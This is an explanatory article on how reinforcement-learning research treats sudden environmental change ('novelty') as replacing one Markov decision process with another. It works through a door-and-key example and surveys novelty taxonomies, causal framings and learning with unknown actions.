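# Novelty in Sequential Decision Making as Change to a Markov Decision Process

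## What is a Markov decision process, and when is a change to one called novelty?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent making a series of choices in an environment. Each choice can earn a reward and changes the situation in which the agent makes its next choice. MDPs underlie most of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error. Reinforcement learning research usually treats the environment's rules as fixed. Researchers who study "open worlds" instead have agents learn under one set of rules and then change the rules without warning. They call such a change a novelty and commonly represent it as the replacement of one MDP, M, by a second, M'.

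### The parts of the model

An MDP has five parts. The set S contains the states, each of which describes everything about the situation that affects what can happen next. The set A contains the actions. The transition function P gives the probability P(s' | s, a) that the environment moves to state s' when the agent takes action a in state s. The reward function R gives the number R(s, a) that the agent receives for that action. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, sets how much a delayed reward counts. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 if it comes one step later and 0.81 if it comes two steps later. Some authors leave γ out. Balloch's doctoral dissertation, *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2024), does so because people often tune the discount to suit their solution method.

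The word "Markov" refers to a restriction on P. In the notation of *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?* (2026) it reads:

P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) = P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, …, s₀, a₀)

The left side uses only the present state and action, the right side uses the whole history, and the two are equal. Whoever defines the states therefore has to include anything from the history that affects what happens next. If a door opens only for someone who picked up a key ten steps ago, the state has to record whether they picked it up.

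A policy, written π, is a rule that picks an action in each state, possibly at random. The return is the sum of the rewards that follow, each with its discount: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. The value of a state under a policy, Vπ(s), is the return that an agent can expect if it starts in s and follows π. Values obey a recursion that bears the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman: the value of a state is the reward for the next action plus γ times the value of wherever that action leads. For the best possible behaviour the recursion takes this form, with the sum running over all next states s':

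V∗(s) = max over a of { R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s' | s, a) · V∗(s') }

The quantity inside the braces is the action's value, Q∗(s, a). The lecture notes *MDP Basics* state the central theorem that exactly one function V∗ solves this equation, and that any policy that always picks an action with the highest Q∗ is optimal. There is always an optimal policy that uses neither chance nor memory. The proof requires γ < 1.

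Everything in the equation except V∗ comes from the process, so an optimal policy is optimal for a particular P and R. If either changes, the agent has the solution to an equation that no longer applies, though by luck that solution may still be good.

### A door and two keys

*NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) illustrates novelty with a small grid world in which an agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. If we leave out the walking, five states remain: no key, yellow key, blue key, both keys, and goal. The three actions are take-yellow, take-blue and open. Taking a key adds it to what the agent holds, or changes nothing if the agent already has it. In M the yellow key opens the door, so choosing open while holding the yellow key, with or without the blue one, earns 1 and moves the agent to the goal, which ends the episode. Without the yellow key, open has no effect.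 All other rewards are 0, nothing happens by chance, and γ = 0.9.

We can calculate the values by working backwards from the goal, which has value 0 because no reward comes after it. With the yellow key or both keys, the agent can open the door at once, so the value is 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1. With only the blue key, the best action is take-yellow, which gives no reward now but leads to a state worth 1, so the value is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. With no key, the same action is best and the value is also 0.9. Taking the blue key or trying the locked door first would waste a step and bring only 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

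| State | take-yellow | take-blue | open | Optimal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No key | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| Yellow key | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Blue key | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| Both keys | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1 |

Each row has a single highest entry, so M has exactly one optimal policy, which is to take the yellow key if the agent doesn't have it and otherwise open the door. The blue key adds nothing to the value of any state, so an agent that has learned M perfectly has no reason to take it.

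The recursion also gives the value of a bad policy, such as one that picks each of the three actions with probability 1/3. Let v be the value of any state in which the agent holds the yellow key. One time in three it opens the door, and otherwise it makes no progress, so v = 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.9 × v, which gives v = 0.83. Without the yellow key, it picks that key up one time in three, so the value w satisfies w = 1/3 × 0.9 × v + 2/3 × 0.9 × w, which gives w = 0.625. The random policy's value at the start is therefore about two thirds of the optimal 0.9.

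A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, drops the assumption made so far that the agent always knows which state it is in. It adds a set of observations and an observation function, which *Two-step dynamic obstacle avoidance* (2023) defines as the probability P(oₜ₊₁ | sₜ₊₁, aₜ) of each observation given the new state and the action that led there. For example, if the agent's camera shows only shades of grey, the yellow-key state and the blue-key state produce the same observation, "one key", and the agent cannot tell from this observation alone what the action open will do. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a standard remedy, in which the agent acts on a belief state that assigns a probability to each hidden state, given everything the agent has observed and done.

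Suppose the keys hang on separate hooks, so that take-yellow still works, and the agent starts with one key that is equally likely to be either colour. If it tries the door, half the time it earns 1. The other half, it learns that its key is blue and continues from a state worth 0.9. The expected value of trying the door is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.905, while taking the yellow key first guarantees 0.9. Trying the door is slightly better because a failed attempt takes only one step and resolves the uncertainty about the key.

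### From closed worlds to M and M'

The standard theory assumes that P and R are stationary, meaning that they do not vary with time. In practice, reinforcement learning also relies on the closed-world assumption that people use the agent in the same process in which it trains. M and M' may each be stationary, but the closed-world assumption still fails at the moment when one replaces the other.

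Much of the effort to study that failure grew out of a research programme that DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced in February 2019 (DARPA, 2019). Its call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), defines novel situations as those that violate a stated or unstated assumption about agents, their environment or their interactions. The examples include a chess game whose objective changes and a poker game in which sevens suddenly become wild. Some earlier work dealt with unfamiliar inputs, notably open-set classification, in which a classifier can flag an image as belonging to none of the classes it was trained on. DARPA judged this too narrow because it did not cover changes to an environment, a task or a goal while a system is running.

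The programme also had one group of teams build software to generate novelty and another group build the agents that had to cope with it. DARPA had complained that researchers in earlier work tested their systems on novelty they had invented themselves. The programme began in November 2019 and was to run until 2023, according to USC Viterbi's *Want to teach an AI novelty* (2020), a university news article about a team that used Monopoly as its test domain. The programme has since ended.

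SAIL-ON began without an agreed theory of novelty. DARPA's call included a draft hierarchy of kinds of novelty and invited applicants to correct it. Langley (2019) approached the problem from the side of the environment in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2020. His example is an underwater vehicle built for one stretch of coast that strays into another, where unfamiliar kelp fouls its propellers and strange currents push it off course. He defines the task by its inputs and outputs. The agent starts with expertise that works in a range of settings, then gets limited experience of an environment where "sudden, unannounced changes degrade performance". It must find out when the changes occurred and what revised expertise would make its performance acceptable again.

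Langley assumes that the changes last and leave much of the world alone, so an agent that relearns everything from scratch wastes effort. He doubts that ordinary reinforcement learning fits the task, because it needs millions of repeated runs. He also argues that progress requires a theory of environmental change, with a formalism for stating how one possible world turns into another. He says the formalism would have to describe space, the things in it, the processes that act on them and the constraints on them, but he expressly declines to propose one.

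Using MDPs fills part of that gap. Balloch and colleagues describe injecting a novelty as transforming an original MDP M into a new MDP M'. Some papers, including Balloch's dissertation, call the two processes source and target. *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2023) adds that the change comes after a number of episodes that can't be known in advance. In the running example, M' might be the world in which the yellow key stops working and the blue key opens the door. The environment here includes everything except how the agent makes decisions, so a broken gripper or a faulty sensor counts as a change to the MDP even though it is part of the agent's body.

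Langley's task begins with a drop in performance, but this formulation also covers changes that cause no drop. If somebody leaves the door unlocked, for example, the agent keeps fetching the yellow key and collecting 0.9 when it could have had 1. That is still a move from M to M', and Balloch and colleagues give missed opportunities like this as one reason for studying novelty.

In another respect, the formulation provides less than Langley wanted. It specifies the source and target processes but little about how one changes into the other. Balloch's dissertation defines a novelty as "a sudden, unanticipatable, previously unseen change" that represents the transformation from source to target. Those adjectives imply an observer who might have seen or anticipated the change, whereas the mapping from a given M to a given M' is the same whichever agent is acting. DARPA's definition in terms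 of violated assumptions also suggests an observer, since someone must hold the assumptions.

### Other things called novelty, and things that resemble it

In reinforcement learning, "novelty" also has another established meaning. When rewards are rare, an agent may never find one, so designers often give it a bonus for reaching states it has seldom visited. Park and Lee (2026), in *Explore Beyond the Boundary Using Entropic Information*, call the quantity behind such bonuses state novelty. The simplest bonus is 1/N(s), where N(s) is the number of visits to state s so far. When there are too many states to count, researchers estimate state novelty from prediction errors or from the entropy of the states. Designers weight the bonus and add it to the ordinary reward, but the process that generates the states does not change.

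The example shows how much the two senses differ. Suppose that in 1,000 episodes of M the agent picks up the yellow key first 999 times and the blue key first only once, then fetches the yellow one as well. Holding only the blue key is then a highly novel state, with a bonus of 1, although the world has not changed. Now suppose the yellow key stops working. The change affects what happens in the yellow-key state, where the bonus is about 0.001, and visit counts do not detect it. A bonus based on errors in predicting the next state would do better, since the agent predicts an open door and finds a closed one. A single method can therefore detect novelty in both senses.

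Balloch and colleagues also distinguish novelty from several neighbouring fields. An outlier is an unusual case relative to a fixed distribution, whereas a novelty changes the distribution. (In the example, a single failed attempt with the yellow key proves a change, because M gives it probability 0. If the lock in M jammed one time in a hundred, one failure would be weak evidence.) In continual learning, an agent works through a sequence of tasks, usually with known boundaries, and researchers test it on all the earlier tasks as well as the current one. Novelty researchers test it only on the current process, which is M before the switch and M' after. Novelty, on this account, includes domain adaptation, in which the features stay the same but their distribution shifts, and also covers changes to the dynamics. The closest field is transfer learning, where the source and target tasks may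 be unrelated and most of the work concerns how to reuse a trained model. Novelty adaptation takes place online, and a transformation, "usually realistic", always links M to M'. Requiring a transformation does little to separate the two fields, because some mapping connects any two MDPs. The only restriction is that it be "realistic", and the definition gives no test for that. In his dissertation, Balloch nevertheless classes adaptation to novelty as a kind of transfer learning, one in which the agent first encounters the target process while already operating in it.

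## Which parts of the process can change?

A designer who wants to turn M into M' can change the states, the actions, the transition probabilities or the rewards. In practice, the designer can also change the observation function described earlier and the initial-state distribution, which gives the probability that an episode begins in each state. The table shows one change of each kind to the door-and-key example. The old policy, which chooses take-yellow until the agent has the yellow key and then chooses open, is worth 0.9 in M.

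| Component | Change | Best value in M' | Old policy's value in M' |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | Take-yellow works only if the agent chooses it twice in a row | 0.81 | 0.81 or undefined |
| Actions | A new action, kick, opens the door without a key and earns 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Transitions | The keys trade hooks, so take-yellow fetches the blue key and take-blue the yellow one | 0.9 | 0 |
| Rewards | Opening the door with both keys in hand earns 2 | 1.62 | 0.9 |
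| Initial-state distribution | Episodes start with the blue key in the agent's hand | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Observation function | The camera shows a lone yellow key in the agent's hand as blue, and a lone blue key as yellow | 0.9 | 0 |

The first row counts as a change of states because the effect of take-yellow now depends on the previous action, and the Markov property requires the state to record that action. This adds two states: "no key, take-yellow just chosen" and the same with the blue key in hand. The old policy has no entry for either. If the agent can't tell them from the old states, it chooses take-yellow again and ends up with 0.81. Adding states also changes P, since a new state makes no difference unless the agent can reach it.

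An optimal policy remains optimal when the start state changes, because it picks a best action in every state. A trained agent may do worse. If it has held the blue key and no other just once in 1,000 episodes, it has had little chance to learn what to do next.

The old policy scores 0 with either the traded hooks or the faulty camera. In the first case, the agent ends up with the blue key and keeps choosing take-yellow, which does nothing because the key from that hook is already in its hand. In the second, the agent holds the right key but sees it as blue, so it also keeps choosing take-yellow. The agent can't tell from its rewards alone whether the problem is in the world or in the camera.

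The key swap from the previous section, in which the yellow key stops working and the blue key opens the door, is not in the table because it changes two components at once. Of the 12 state-action pairs outside the goal, the swap affects two: choosing open with only the yellow key, and choosing open with only the blue key. In both cases the next state changes, and so does R(s, a), because a successful opening earns the reward of 1. Many authors instead write the reward as R(s, a, s') and attach the 1 to arriving at the goal. In that notation, the swap changes only P.

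### Changes listed by component

*NovelGym* (Goel, Wei and colleagues, 2024) comes close to listing the possible changes by component. NovelGym is a grid world in which an agent breaks trees, collects materials, trades, and crafts the parts of a pogo stick. The paper defines an environment E as a grid, a set of entities with properties, a set of recipes, a set of states, a set of basic actions, a transition function τ and a cost function. A change is a function v: E → E' that may alter the layout, entities, recipes, actions, transition function or costs, in any combination.

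The six kinds overlap. The recipe for a platinum axe takes one unit of platinum, one stick and two planks. If it required three planks, an agent that tried to craft with two would get nothing instead of an axe, so the transition function would change along with the recipe. Making a tree unbreakable changes both an entity and the effect of the break action. The layout, entity and recipe categories describe more specifically why the transitions differ, which is useful to a designer who has to edit a particular part of the program.

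As written, τ returns a single next state given the actions of the agent and any other moving entities, so it can't represent a lock that jams one time in a hundred unless another entity's action supplies the chance. The costs cover actions, such as 1 for moving a step or 5 for breaking a tree. Goals, rewards and sensors are part of the agent's description, so a camera fault counts as a change to the agent. Balloch and colleagues instead place the sensors in the environment. Goel and colleagues also hold that a change to E is a novelty only for an agent that has not met it before and can't derive it from what it knows.

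Balloch's dissertation follows the practice in transfer learning and groups the components into a domain, {S, A, P}, and a task, {R, Π∗}, where Π∗ is the set of optimal solutions. A change to the reward alters only the task. If take-blue began to fail half the time, only the domain would change, because no optimal policy uses that action. Balloch calls a change with no effect on the optimal solution a nuisance novelty, and confines his experiments to changes that alter both domain and task. However, the grouping mixes components that a designer can edit directly, such as P and R, with Π∗, which follows from them and can be changed only indirectly.

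### What changes, and what it does to the solution

NovGrid's ontology, which Balloch and colleagues published in 2022 and Balloch kept in his dissertation, sorts novelties along three dimensions. First, a novelty may concern objects, meaning anything in the environment that nobody controls, or actions, meaning when the agent's actions work and what effects they have. Second, it may concern a property of one thing (unary), such as whether a door is locked, or a relation between things (non-unary), such as which key opens which door. Third, it may be a barrier, a delta or a shortcut, depending on how it affects the best solutions. NovGrid covers the twelve combinations with eleven sample novelties, because one of them, a switch that locks or unlocks a door, serves for two.

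| | Barrier | Delta | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object, unary | An unlocked door is now locked | The goal is somewhere else | A locked door is now unlocked |
| Object, non-unary | The door needs two keys instead of one | A different key opens the door | Lava is now harmless |
| Action, unary | The agent must give the pick-up command twice | The agent can handle only blue things instead of only yellow ones | The agent can pick things up from two squares away |
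| Action, non-unary | Actions no longer succeed every time | Carrying something changes how the agent's actions work | The agent moves two squares at a time |

The object/action and unary/non-unary distinctions describe how the designer expresses the change, and applying them requires some judgement. For example, Balloch and colleagues describe the longer reach for picking things up as a change to "the relational preconditions of an action", but their table lists it as unary.

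To tell a barrier from a shortcut, one has to solve both processes and compare their best solutions. In M, the best solution takes two steps and is worth 0.9. If the door needs both keys, the best solution takes three steps and is worth 0.81, so the change is a barrier. If the door is unlocked, the best solution takes one step and is worth 1, so the change is a shortcut. If the blue key replaces the yellow one, the best solution still takes two steps and is worth 0.9, so the change is a delta.

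Under the published definition of delta novelty, "the optima in the solution distribution are the same before and after novelty ...". Taken literally, this excludes the example that follows it, a door that comes to need a different key. The only optimal solution in M is to take the yellow key and open the door, which no longer works once the door needs the blue key. The definitions of barrier and shortcut compare the lengths of solutions, so "the same" must mean the same length. Delta then also covers changes that don't affect the solution, such as making the take-blue action fail often. Elsewhere in the dissertation, Balloch describes the dimension by whether the target process is more, less or "similarly as complex to solve for a given agent". This is a different criterion, because two solutions can be equally long even if one is much harder for a particular agent to find.

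A novelty can also lengthen the best solution while increasing its reward. Balloch and colleagues introduce their categories by whether a novelty hinders or helps future reward, but then define them by solution length. If opening the door with both keys earns 2, the best solution grows from two steps to three, as with a barrier, but its value rises from 0.9 to 1.62. NovGrid avoids such cases by leaving out changes to the reward. Chance causes a smaller discrepancy between length and reward. If take-yellow fails half the time, the best policy needs three steps on average, the same number as when the agent must choose take-yellow twice. Its value is slightly higher, however, at 0.818 compared with 0.81, because with discounting the early successes gain more than the late ones lose.

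### Changes to the rules and changes to the scenario

Langley had asked for a formalism for describing how one possible world turns into another. *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck, 2023) offers one, a language called T-SAL. It builds on PDDL, a notation for describing problems to planning programs. T-SAL divides an environment into a domain and a scenario generator. The domain contains the rules: the types of object, the functions whose values make up a state, the actions with their preconditions and effects, and the events and processes that happen without anyone choosing them. The scenario generator draws a starting state at random and contains the performance measure, a formula for how well an agent has done.

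An R-transformation edits the domain, and a T-transformation edits the scenario generator. The letters come from a theory of creativity and don't match MDP notation. An R-transformation changes S, A or P, whereas a T-transformation changes the reward function R or the initial-state distribution. Molineaux and colleagues define 30 R-transformations, such as adding a type of object, removing a precondition or changing the probability of an event. Of the six T-transformations, five change how the generator sets up the starting state, and the sixth replaces the performance measure.

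A novelty in this framework is a sequence of such edits, which a program applies one after another. One of the paper's examples comes from Cart-Pole, a standard control problem in which an agent pushes a cart to keep a pole upright. The novelty gives each agent a limited budget for pushing. It takes four edits:

1. Add a function that stores each agent's remaining budget.
2. Add a precondition that the budget must exceed the force of the push.
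3. Add an effect that subtracts the force from the budget.
4. Have the scenario generator give every agent a budget of 100 at the start.

Edits 1 to 3 are R-transformations and edit 4 is a T-transformation, so the distinction applies to individual edits, and a whole novelty may contain both kinds. Listing the edits, rather than giving only M and M', shows exactly how M becomes M'. Other researchers can repeat the sequence exactly, apply it to a different starting environment where the edits make sense, or have a program generate new sequences at random and check that the resulting environment is legal.

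Molineaux and colleagues use the language to write a logical test for each of eight categories of novelty. Researchers in DARPA's SAIL-ON programme had agreed on these categories but had defined them only in words, and the groups that generated novelties applied them in different ways. Here the "tested agent" is the agent whose response to novelty the researchers want to study, and an "entity" is an object or an agent.

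| Category | What the edits must do to pass the test |
|---|---|
| Objects | Add or reclassify a type of object, add a function that applies to objects, or change the starting values of one; the function must affect what happens or how agents score |
| Agents | Do the same for a type of agent |
| Actions | Change a precondition or effect of an action that the tested agent's type cannot perform |
| Relations | Add, redistribute, or insert into or remove from a condition, a function of two or more entities that stays constant during an episode |
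| Interactions | Add or remove an action's effect on a function of two or more entities |
| Environments | Change functions, events or processes outside the agents' control |
| Goals | Replace the performance measure |
| Events | Change an event that depends partly on the agents' actions and partly on things outside their control |

The programme's categories were meant to be mutually exclusive, but a single change can pass more than one test. The paper's example of a relation novelty is a minimum distance between blocks and carts. This change adds a function that applies to objects and affects when an agent may push, so it also passes the object test.

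The action test is narrower than its name suggests. None of NovGrid's action novelties would pass it, because they all change what the tested agent's own actions do. No novelty could pass it in a world with only one agent. Even the push budget, which Molineaux and colleagues give as an example of an action novelty, appears to fail, because it applies to an action that every agent can perform.

The key swap shows how much a novelty's classification depends on how the designer writes the domain. Suppose the domain contains a function fits(key, door), the action open requires a key that fits, and the scenario generator decides which key fits. The swap is then an edit to the generator, which is a T-transformation and passes both the object test and the relation test. Suppose instead that open requires the agent to hold a key and requires that key to be yellow. The swap then removes the requirement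 "yellow" and adds "blue", which makes two R-transformations. The action test fails because the tested agent performs the action, the relation test fails because colour is a property of one entity, and the other six categories don't apply. The agent faces the same door in both versions, but the change belongs to two categories in the first and none in the second. Molineaux and colleagues acknowledge that design choices have in some cases moved a novelty from one category to another, and add that an agent that has learned its own description of the environment may categorize novelties differently from a human observer.

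They also acknowledge that T-SAL can't specify which parts of the state an agent can observe. It can't represent the loss of a GPS signal, for example. Of the process's components, these schemes handle the observation function worst. NovelGym puts the sensors in the agent. NovGrid fixes the size and shape of the observations, and none of its sample novelties is a sensor fault.

### Novelty as an intervention

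Clary (2023), in *Assessing Learned Representations under Open-World Novelty*, proposes describing the change in causal terms. A causal model consists of variables and, for each variable, a rule that computes its value from its causes and possibly from chance. An intervention replaces one of these values or rules and leaves the others unchanged. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes questions about what would happen under an intervention from those about what an agent passively observes and those about what would have happened had someone acted differently. Clary accepts that open-world learning in general allows any form of novelty, but limits the thesis to novelties that amount to replacing one value or set with another in a "relational causal model" of the original world, meaning a causal model that also covers relations among objects.

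In the door example, let one variable record which key fits the lock. Whether the door opens depends on that variable, the keys in the agent's hand and the action. The key swap changes the variable's value from "yellow" to "blue" and changes no other rule, so an agent with this model can keep what it knows about picking up keys and about the reward for opening the door. In the plain MDP, P is a table of probabilities, and an agent that knows only that P has changed can't tell which entries are still correct. Clary wants to find the conditions under which an agent can use data from the old world to correctly answer a causal question about the new one.

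Clary also proposes a taxonomy of interventions based on which variable is affected and what role that variable plays in generating the environment. Like the T-SAL categories, this taxonomy would depend on the choice of model. If the model had separate variables for whether the yellow key works and whether the blue key works, the swap would take two interventions instead of one. Clary concedes that choosing the right causal variables is hard in general. The two-page research plan mentions a preliminary taxonomy and proof sketches but contains neither.

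Working simulators already let designers inject changes this way. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes CausalWorld, in which a user or the agent can intervene on variables that determine how the environment behaves. By choosing the variables, the user controls how similar two tasks are. Alchemy, a video game that the survey also covers, samples a new hidden causal structure for every episode.

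### One change, several labels

Which of S, A, P and R a change affects depends on how the process is written down. For example, an agent might have to reach a goal in a grid with 16 open squares. If the state is only the agent's position, there are 16 states, and the reward function gives 1 for reaching a particular square. Moving the goal then changes R, and also P if reaching the goal ends the episode. If the state also includes the goal's position, there are 16 × 16 = 256 states, and the reward function gives 1 when the agent's position becomes equal to the goal's. Moving the goal then changes only the initial-state distribution.

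An optimal policy for the 256-state process covers every goal, whereas a policy for the 16-state process covers only one. So, as Balloch and colleagues note, an agent trained on randomly arranged grids may lose little performance when the goal moves.

NovGrid states that the number of actions and the shape of the observations stay fixed, and that it does not consider changes to the agent's rewards. Yet its sample novelties include a moved goal. This is consistent with leaving out reward changes only if the state includes the goal's position, or if "reward" means the general rule that the agent is rewarded for reaching the goal.

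The lava novelty is harder to classify because the sources give different rewards for stepping into lava. In the 2022 paper, lava ends the episode "with no reward". If so, making it harmless changes only what happens after the agent steps on it, and the rewards stay fixed, as assumed. Balloch's dissertation repeats that description and elsewhere calls lava a zero-reward terminal state, but the caption to its illustration of the same novelty gives the reward as −1. If the caption is right, making lava safe also removes a penalty, so R changes. The dissertation's version of the assumption would still hold, because it excludes only changes to the reward for reaching the goal. The difference can affect behaviour even before the novelty. An agent that can't find the goal loses nothing by stepping into lava if the reward is 0, but if the reward is −1, it does better to wander forever.

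A new state or action can likewise become a change in transitions if the process includes it from the start. Let S⁺ contain all the states of M and M', and let A⁺ contain all their actions. M can be rewritten on these larger sets so that no transition leads from an old state to a new one and every new action duplicates an old one. The old states keep their optimal values, because the agent can't reach a new state or do anything new. (Making the new actions do nothing, with zero reward, would be simpler, but doing nothing would then become the best choice where every other reward is negative.) Once M' is rewritten in the same way, the two processes have the same states and actions and differ only in P and R. In the door example, adding the kick action changes only P if the reward is for arriving at the goal. Kick does the same as take-blue before the change and opens the door afterwards.

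NovGrid uses much the same approach. The number of actions never changes, but an action that did nothing before the novelty may have an effect afterwards, and states that never occurred before may begin to occur.

Even a change in P can be described as a change in the starting state. If each state in the door example also records which key fits the lock, the five states become nine, since each of the four combinations of keys now has two versions and there is still one goal. A single transition function then covers both locks and never changes. If the keys are swapped between episodes, the only difference is that episodes start with "blue fits" instead of "yellow fits". The agent can't see this record, so it faces the kind of partially observable process described earlier.

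Labels such as "transition change" or "action novelty" therefore depend on how the process is described as well as on the change itself. Two research groups can compare results by category only if they describe their environments in the same way. Molineaux and colleagues say that an earlier framework by two of them, which compared the processes before and after a change as partially observable MDPs, left much less freedom to describe one change in several ways. However, that framework couldn't express the path between the two processes or the categories that people find intuitive.

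None of these rewritings changes the length or value of the best solution. Moving a fact from P into the state, for example, leaves the agent with the same possible sequences of actions and rewards. The notation therefore does not affect whether a novelty is a barrier, a delta or a shortcut, though it does affect whether the novelty concerns an object or an action. The rewritings assume that somebody can list the extra states and actions before the change happens. A designer who knows both M and M' can do that, but an agent that has only experienced M may be unable to represent a kick or a third key in its model.

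## What if the agent does not know that a state or action exists?

A designer can list the action kick from the start, but that doesn't help an agent that learned M with only three actions. Its table of action values has columns for take-yellow, take-blue and open but none for kick, so the agent has no belief, right or wrong, about what kicking does.

Researchers call this condition unawareness, which differs from uncertainty. An uncertain agent knows that the kick action exists and can estimate its value. Suppose it thinks that a kick opens the door with probability q and otherwise wastes a step. With no key in hand, kicking is worth q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81 + 0.19q, while fetching the yellow key is worth 0.9. For a single episode, the kick is worth trying if q is above 0.47. An agent that expects many more episodes should try it at a much lower q, because if the kick works,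 the agent can use it in every later episode. An unaware agent has no q, so it can't do either calculation.

Ordinary exploration methods don't solve this. RMAX, an algorithm by Brafman and Tennenholtz, treats every action the agent hasn't tried often enough as if it earned the highest possible reward. The agent therefore tries every action it knows about, but it doesn't know about kick. Unfamiliar states are easier to handle. If a familiar action leads somewhere new, the agent can add that state to its model, provided it can tell the new state from the old ones.

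### An action for finding actions

*MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2014) considers an agent that suspects it is missing something. An agent without that suspicion can only carry on as before. The paper distinguishes potential actions, such as every combination of key presses and mouse movements in a video game, from the much smaller set of useful ones. The agent starts with some of the useful actions and one called explore. Exploring may reveal a new action, which the agent can use from then on, and otherwise leaves the state as it was. An earlier version of the paper (2010) describes two copies of each state, one for an agent that has just discovered something and one for an agent that hasn't.

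The discovery probability D(j, t) is the chance that the t-th exploration in a state succeeds, given that the first t − 1 failed and j actions remain to be found. It may rise with t, as when someone feels for the power button on a phone and has less surface left to search after each miss. It may also fall, as when a mathematician has looked for a proof for so long that they have reason to suspect there may not be one. If each exploration tests a random member of a finite set of potential actions, D does not change with t.

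Whether the agent can learn to behave near-optimally depends on the sum D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + D(1, 3) + .... "Near-optimally" means that for any margin ε and any failure probability δ, the agent eventually gets an average reward within ε of the best possible, with probability at least 1 − δ. If the sum is infinite, Halpern and colleagues' URMAX algorithm achieves this. If the sum is finite and no single exploration is certain to succeed, no algorithm can guarantee it.

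Of two similar formulas for D, one meets this condition and the other does not. If the t-th exploration succeeds with probability 1/(t + 1), the chance that the first T explorations all fail is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × T/(T + 1) = 1/(T + 1), which approaches 0 as T grows. If the probability is instead 1/(t + 1)², as in an example from Halpern and colleagues, the chance that they all fail is the product of the factors 1 − 1/n² from n = 2 to n = T + 1. Each factor equals (n − 1)/n × (n + 1)/n, so most terms cancel, leaving (T + 2)/(2(T + 1)), which stays above 1/2 for every T.

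| Explorations so far | Chance of discovery if D = 1/(t + 1) | Chance of discovery if D = 1/(t + 1)² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.495 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.5 |

In the second case, an agent has an even chance of never discovering the kick, however long it explores. It earns 1 per episode if it finds the kick and 0.9 otherwise, so even if it lost no reward while exploring, it could expect at most 0.95 per episode. This limit holds even if the agent knows that exactly one action is missing and what that action would earn.

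Even if the agent is certain to discover an action eventually, discovery can be slow. With D = 1/(t + 1), the expected number of explorations is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., which is infinite. URMAX explores each state until the values of D(1, t) add up to ln(4N/δ), where N is an upper bound on the number of states. The chance of having missed an action in that state is then at most δ/(4N). For the five states of the door example and δ = 0.05, this takes about 600 explorations per state if D is always 0.01, and about 610 if D = 1/(t + 1). With δ = 0.0005, it takes about 1,060 and 61,000. Both forms of D still allow learning in polynomial time. In general, this is possible only if the sum of the first T values of D(1, t) grows at least as fast as some multiple of ln T. If the sum grows like ln(ln T), learning takes exponential time.

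URMAX doesn't require the number of states or actions in advance, because it can start with guesses and keep raising them. It does require D, which Halpern and colleagues treat as the agent's subjective probability. This requirement is demanding because whether the sum is infinite depends on explorations that haven't happened yet, so the agent can't determine it from any amount of past experience.

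The theorems also concern an action that was available all along. When URMAX has upper bounds on the numbers of states and actions, it permanently stops exploring a state after the required number of attempts. If kicking the door starts to work only after that, the agent won't discover it.

### A robot with 282 billion potential actions

*MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* (Rong, Halpern and Saxena, 2020) tested URMAX on a simulated humanoid robot that had to get from the centre of an arena to the edge, five metres away. An action was a sequence of up to four postures lasting about half a second, and it counted as useful if it moved the robot without making it fall. With three possible positions for each of six leg and ankle joints, the robot had (3⁶)⁴ = 282,429,536,481 potential actions. It found 89 useful ones in 24 hours by testing at random. With two positions per joint, it had 16,777,216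 potential actions and found 131 useful ones.

In a third run, an expert gave hints, for example that the mirror image of a useful action is probably useful too. This run produced 180 useful actions. The best gait covered 0.084 metres per action with hints, compared with 0.068 and 0.043 in the runs without them. Each setting had only one run, and the run with hints also used more ankle positions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the hints. Across the three runs, the robot learned more than 15 ways of reaching the edge without falling. A simpler method, which repeated each useful action, found one in 24 hours. Bad hints made the robot do worse than random testing.

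The robot was unaware only in a weak sense. Its programmers had defined all the potential actions, but it did not know which ones were useful. If the robot tests actions at random from a fixed list, D stays constant, so the sum is infinite. Rong and colleagues also represent a teacher by a constant β, the minimum chance that an exploration finds a missing action if there is one. The learning time then depends on the number of useful actions instead of the number of potential ones.

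### Actions that come and go

Sometimes the agent knows all the actions but can't always use them, for example because a road is closed or an advertiser has run out of money. In *Planning and Learning with Stochastic Action Sets*, Boutilier, Cohen and colleagues (2018) assume a fixed base set of actions, with a random subset available at each step. The probability that a subset is available may depend on the current state but not on earlier events. The agent is uncertain about which actions will be available, but it is not unaware of any action.

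Ignoring the uncertainty can reduce the agent's reward. In one of their examples, an agent can stay in its present state or go to a second one, and earns 1/2 either way. In the second state, the action up earns 1 but is available only with probability p. The alternative earns 0, and both actions lead back to the first state. An agent that plans as if up were always available keeps going to the second state and averages (1/2 + p)/2 per step. If p is 0.2, it averages 0.35, whereas staying put would earn 0.5.

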